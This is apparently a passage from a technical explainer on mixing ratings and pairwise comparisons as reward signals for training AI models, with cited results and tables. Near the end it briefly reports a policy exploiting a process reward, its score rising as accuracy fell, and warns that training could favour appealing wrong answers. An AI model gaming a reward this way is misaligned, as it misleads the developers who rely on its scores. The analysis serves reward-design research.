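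Counting cycles tests whether the comparisons fit any reward function. Suppose three different raters each compare one of the three pairs formed from answers A, B and C. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the results form a cycle 25% of the time if the answers are equally good, and less often otherwise. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the rate is 13%. A rate clearly above 25% across many such triples therefore rules the model out. If the raters come from three equal groups whose rankings form a cycle, as in the earlier three-judge example, the rate is 33%.

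A high consistency score also needs a baseline. In *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement* (2026), 83–89% of each evaluator's choices fitted the ranking implied by those same choices. Each evaluator judged 170 pairs drawn from 130 texts, so a text appeared in fewer than three pairs on average. With so few comparisons, even random choices would fit their own implied ranking fairly well, which is why the researchers used permutation tests to estimate the fit expected by chance.

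*PreResQ-R1* (2025), a method for training models to judge image quality, rewards the model for ordering three images consistently. This makes the model's scores more coherent, but it can't remove a real cycle in people's preferences.

### Why two signals can narrow down the reward

If the tests find no conflict, using both signals can reveal more about the reward function than either one alone. Skalse and colleagues prove in Theorem 4.1 that this happens whenever each signal resolves some ambiguity that the other leaves. A reward function must fit both signals to remain a candidate, so combining them rules out functions that fit only one.

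In the egg example, comparisons show that answers A, B and C have rewards $c+2$, $c+1$ and $c$, but they don't reveal the value of $c$. A single label of 2 for answer A doesn't reveal the rewards of B and C. Together, the label and the comparisons give 2, 1 and 0. Knowing these values would help a developer who wants the model to stay silent when its best answer falls below a fixed standard. Skalse and colleagues caution that most kinds of data leave similar ambiguity about the reward in any one environment, so a second source may add little.

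The theorem assumes that the labels and comparisons reflect the same reward function. Suppose the label instead records whether the yolk set, so that measuring A, B and C would give rewards of 1, 1 and 0. A developer who measures only A and combines its label with the comparisons would infer rewards of 1, 0 and −1. These values fit the available data, so the developer would not notice that B's label is 1 rather than 0. Measuring B would expose the conflict, because no reward function can give A and B equal rewards and also put A one point ahead. Some overlap between the two signals is therefore useful, even when it looks redundant.

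### Ratings for the scale, comparisons for the order

Several methods estimate a single set of scores from both labels and comparisons. Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, treat a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item whose score the model also learns. If that item had a reward of 1 and raters followed the usual logistic link, the egg answers would get a thumbs-up 73%, 50% and 27% of the time. In their simulations, using both signals worked better than using either alone when the order of the best items mattered most and the learner could choose which of them to compare. *From pairwise comparisons and rating to a unified quality scale* is an earlier framework with the same aim.

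Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, use cheap thumbs-up ratings early to find promising candidates, then increasingly use comparisons to separate the closest ones. They warn that choosing whichever judgement most reduces uncertainty about the scores would collect too many ratings. Ratings reveal the average quality of all the candidates, which reduces that uncertainty but doesn't help identify the best ones.

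In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had fifteen experts rate 150 Chinese paintings from 1 to 5 and also compare them in pairs, with five experts judging each category of painting. Agreement between experts, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for rankings based on comparisons and 0.697 for rankings based on ratings. The researchers used the comparisons to order the paintings and the ratings that experts agreed on most to anchor that order to the 1-to-5 scale.

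Two ways of combining the signals gave nearly identical scores, but both used the same fixed points, so the similarity doesn't show that the scores are right. Higher agreement between experts also doesn't show that their ratings and comparisons follow the same reward function. The data would suit the test on doubly labelled pairs well.

### Learning from rewards and duels at once

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Fusing Reward and Dueling Feedback in Stochastic Bandits*, study a learner that gets both signals in every round. It picks one option and sees a reward, and also picks a pair of options and sees which one wins. This gives it two kinds of regret. The reward-based regret is the reward lost by not always picking the best option. The dueling-based regret measures how far the options in each duel fall short of the best one, based on how often the best one would beat them. The total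 is

$$R_T = \alpha R_T^{(R)} + (1-\alpha) R_T^{(D)}$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much each kind counts.

For an inferior option, let $\Delta_R$ be its shortfall in reward and $\Delta_D$ the amount by which the best option's chance of beating it exceeds 50%. The paper's first algorithm, ElimFusion, keeps one list of candidates and removes an option as soon as either signal shows it is worse. In each round, DecoFusion explores with one signal and uses the other to play the option that currently looks best. It picks the signal for exploring at random, with odds that depend on $\alpha$. When $\alpha$ is 0.8, losses in reward count four times as much as losses in duels, and DecoFusion explores with duels 94% of the time.

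The table gives the bound on the regret from one inferior option as a multiple of $\log T$, ignoring constants. The example has $K = 3$ options, $\alpha = 0.5$, $\Delta_R = 0.1$ and $\Delta_D = 0.3$.

| Method | Bound | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Separate algorithms | $\dfrac{\alpha\Delta_R + (1-\alpha)\Delta_D}{\min(\Delta_R^2,\, \Delta_D^2)}$ | 20 |
| ElimFusion | $\dfrac{\alpha\Delta_R + (1-\alpha)\Delta_D}{\max(\Delta_R^2,\, \Delta_D^2/K)}$ | 6.7 |
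| DecoFusion | $\min\!\left(\dfrac{\alpha}{\Delta_R},\, \dfrac{1-\alpha}{\Delta_D}\right)$ | 1.7 |

For each option, DecoFusion gathers only the kind of evidence that adds less regret. Its regret bound is the best possible up to a constant, provided that the most efficient way to identify an inferior option is to compare it with the best one. If $\alpha$ is 0 or 1, mistakes with one signal add no regret, so DecoFusion explores only with that signal and its regret stops growing with $T$. In one simulation, ElimFusion had about 41 times as much regret as DecoFusion.

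These guarantees don't need a known link function, but they need the two signals to rank every pair of options the same way, which is a stronger condition than agreeing on the best option. Suppose one option gives correct answers 60% of the time and another 40%, but raters choose the second in 73% of duels. ElimFusion needs roughly a tenth as many rounds to reject the first option based on duels as it needs to reject the second based on rewards, so it will usually discard the better option permanently.

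### What laboratories do

Laboratories mostly use the two signals on different prompts, so they don't have to reconcile them on the same answer. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company StepFun, describes using programs to check logic, code and instruction-following, and a model to check answers in science and maths. For tasks without a checkable answer, a reward model trained on preference pairs compares each response with a fixed reference response. Thinking Machines similarly recommends pairwise feedback in *Learning from Preferences* for tasks where a program can't run a simple test of correctness.

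*ZGCM-1* (2026) uses a different measured reward for each subject. Maths answers score 0 or 1, code scores the fraction of tests it passes, and general tasks are scored on their own criteria for correctness or instruction following. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning without a preference reward model, because a program could check the answer to every prompt and the developers wanted to avoid a reward model whose noise might dominate training.

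Others use the signals in sequence. DeepSeek-R1's developers, for example, added preference-based rewards only after a phase of reinforcement learning on rule-based ones. According to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), the later supervised and preference-based stages improved the model's language skills.

When each prompt has only one kind of reward, the mix of prompts largely determines how much each signal affects training. The scale of the rewards can still matter if they share an optimiser. *Bootstrapped Mixed Rewards for RL Post-Training* (2025) measures the average of each reward before training and uses these averages to set fixed scales, so that one reward doesn't dominate merely because its numbers are larger.

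### Measured results of mixing

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of mixing the signals, keeping the optimiser the same. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 prompts per stage, using a program to check maths answers and a preference reward model to score chat answers. When they used both signals in one stage, they divided the reward model's scores by 20 to bring the scales closer together.

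| Training | MATH500 | AIME | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Checker on maths | 79.8 | 14.3 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Reward model on chat | 79.2 | 11.7 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
| Both at once, half of each | 81.0 | 14.1 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
| Checker, then reward model | 83.2 | 14.7 | 48.8 | 80.3 |
| Reward model, then checker | 80.4 | 13.2 | 52.2 | 80.2 |

Mixing kept the gains in maths and most of the gains in chat, though every mixture scored somewhat lower on AlpacaEval than chat training alone. The two-stage runs had twice as much training, so their higher maths scores don't show that separating the signals works better. Chat training also raised the MATH500 score almost as much as maths training did. Both kinds of training may have brought out abilities the model already had. The gain from chat training doesn't mean that the reward model can recognise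 correct maths, since it scored only chat answers.

Conflicts matter more when both signals apply to the same answer. The G3PO method of Pronesti and colleagues samples a group of answers and ranks the correct ones above the incorrect ones. Within each set, it orders the answers using a process reward model, which scores steps of reasoning. It then spaces the training weights evenly from +2 for the top answer to −2 for the bottom one. The table gives average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks.

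| Training signal | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correctness only | 37.4% |
| Process reward only | 36.4% |
| Weighted sum, 20% correctness | 36.0% |
| Weighted sum, 50% correctness | 37.5% |
| Weighted sum, 80% correctness | 39.5% |
| G3PO | 42.1% |

Pronesti and colleagues attribute G3PO's lead to the strict priority it gives to correctness. But by their own analysis, if the process scores lie between 0 and 1, any weight above 50% on correctness also puts every correct answer ahead of every incorrect one. Strict priority therefore can't explain the lead over the 80% mixture, which probably has more to do with using ranks instead of reward sizes. The maths results also come from a single run of each method.

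G3PO reduced the damage from exploiting the process reward but didn't prevent it. When training ran three times as long, the average process score rose from 0.64 to 0.77 while accuracy fell by 0.5 points. With an equal mixture, the score rose from 0.65 to 0.91 and accuracy fell by 1.6 points.

The method also ranks every answer that passes the correctness check above every answer that fails, even if a faulty test rejected a correct answer. If every answer in a group gets the same result, only the process reward orders them. In the `get_annotation` example, where 1% of repairs pass the tests, this would happen in about 92% of groups of eight. A good preference signal could then favour the working repairs that the tests wrongly reject. But if all the answers really are wrong, ranking them this way could train the policy to write more appealing wrong answers.

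Two other experiments suggest that how the signals are combined matters. *VeriGate* (2026) found that adding the correctness reward to every step's process reward worked less well than using correctness to decide when to apply step-level rewards. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), adding programmed checks to two kinds of model-based score improved results on IFEval, a test of instruction-following. IFEval uses instructions that a program can check, so it may favour this addition.

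### Choosing a signal

| What the developer finds | Use | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictions match the prediction in every group | Either, or both | One reward function explains both signals, so cost can decide |
| The signals agree on order, but raters use the scale differently | Both | Comparisons give the order and a few reliable labels fix the scale |
| The signals agree on order, but the predicted percentages fail | Labels for the gaps | The assumed link function gives the wrong gaps |
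| Raters prefer worse outcomes that they cannot see | Labels first, comparisons to break ties | Appeal should not outweigh a reliable measurement |
| The measurement rejects good answers | Comparisons until the test is fixed | Raters can recognise successes that the test misses |
| The measurement is right but covers only part of quality | Both | Comparisons add qualities such as clarity |
| There are too many cycles, or groups of raters disagree | Labels on a common scale, or separate policies for each group | One reward function cannot represent everyone's choices |
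| Nobody can check the outcome | Comparisons, with ratings of importance if prompts compete | Raters' judgement is the only signal available |
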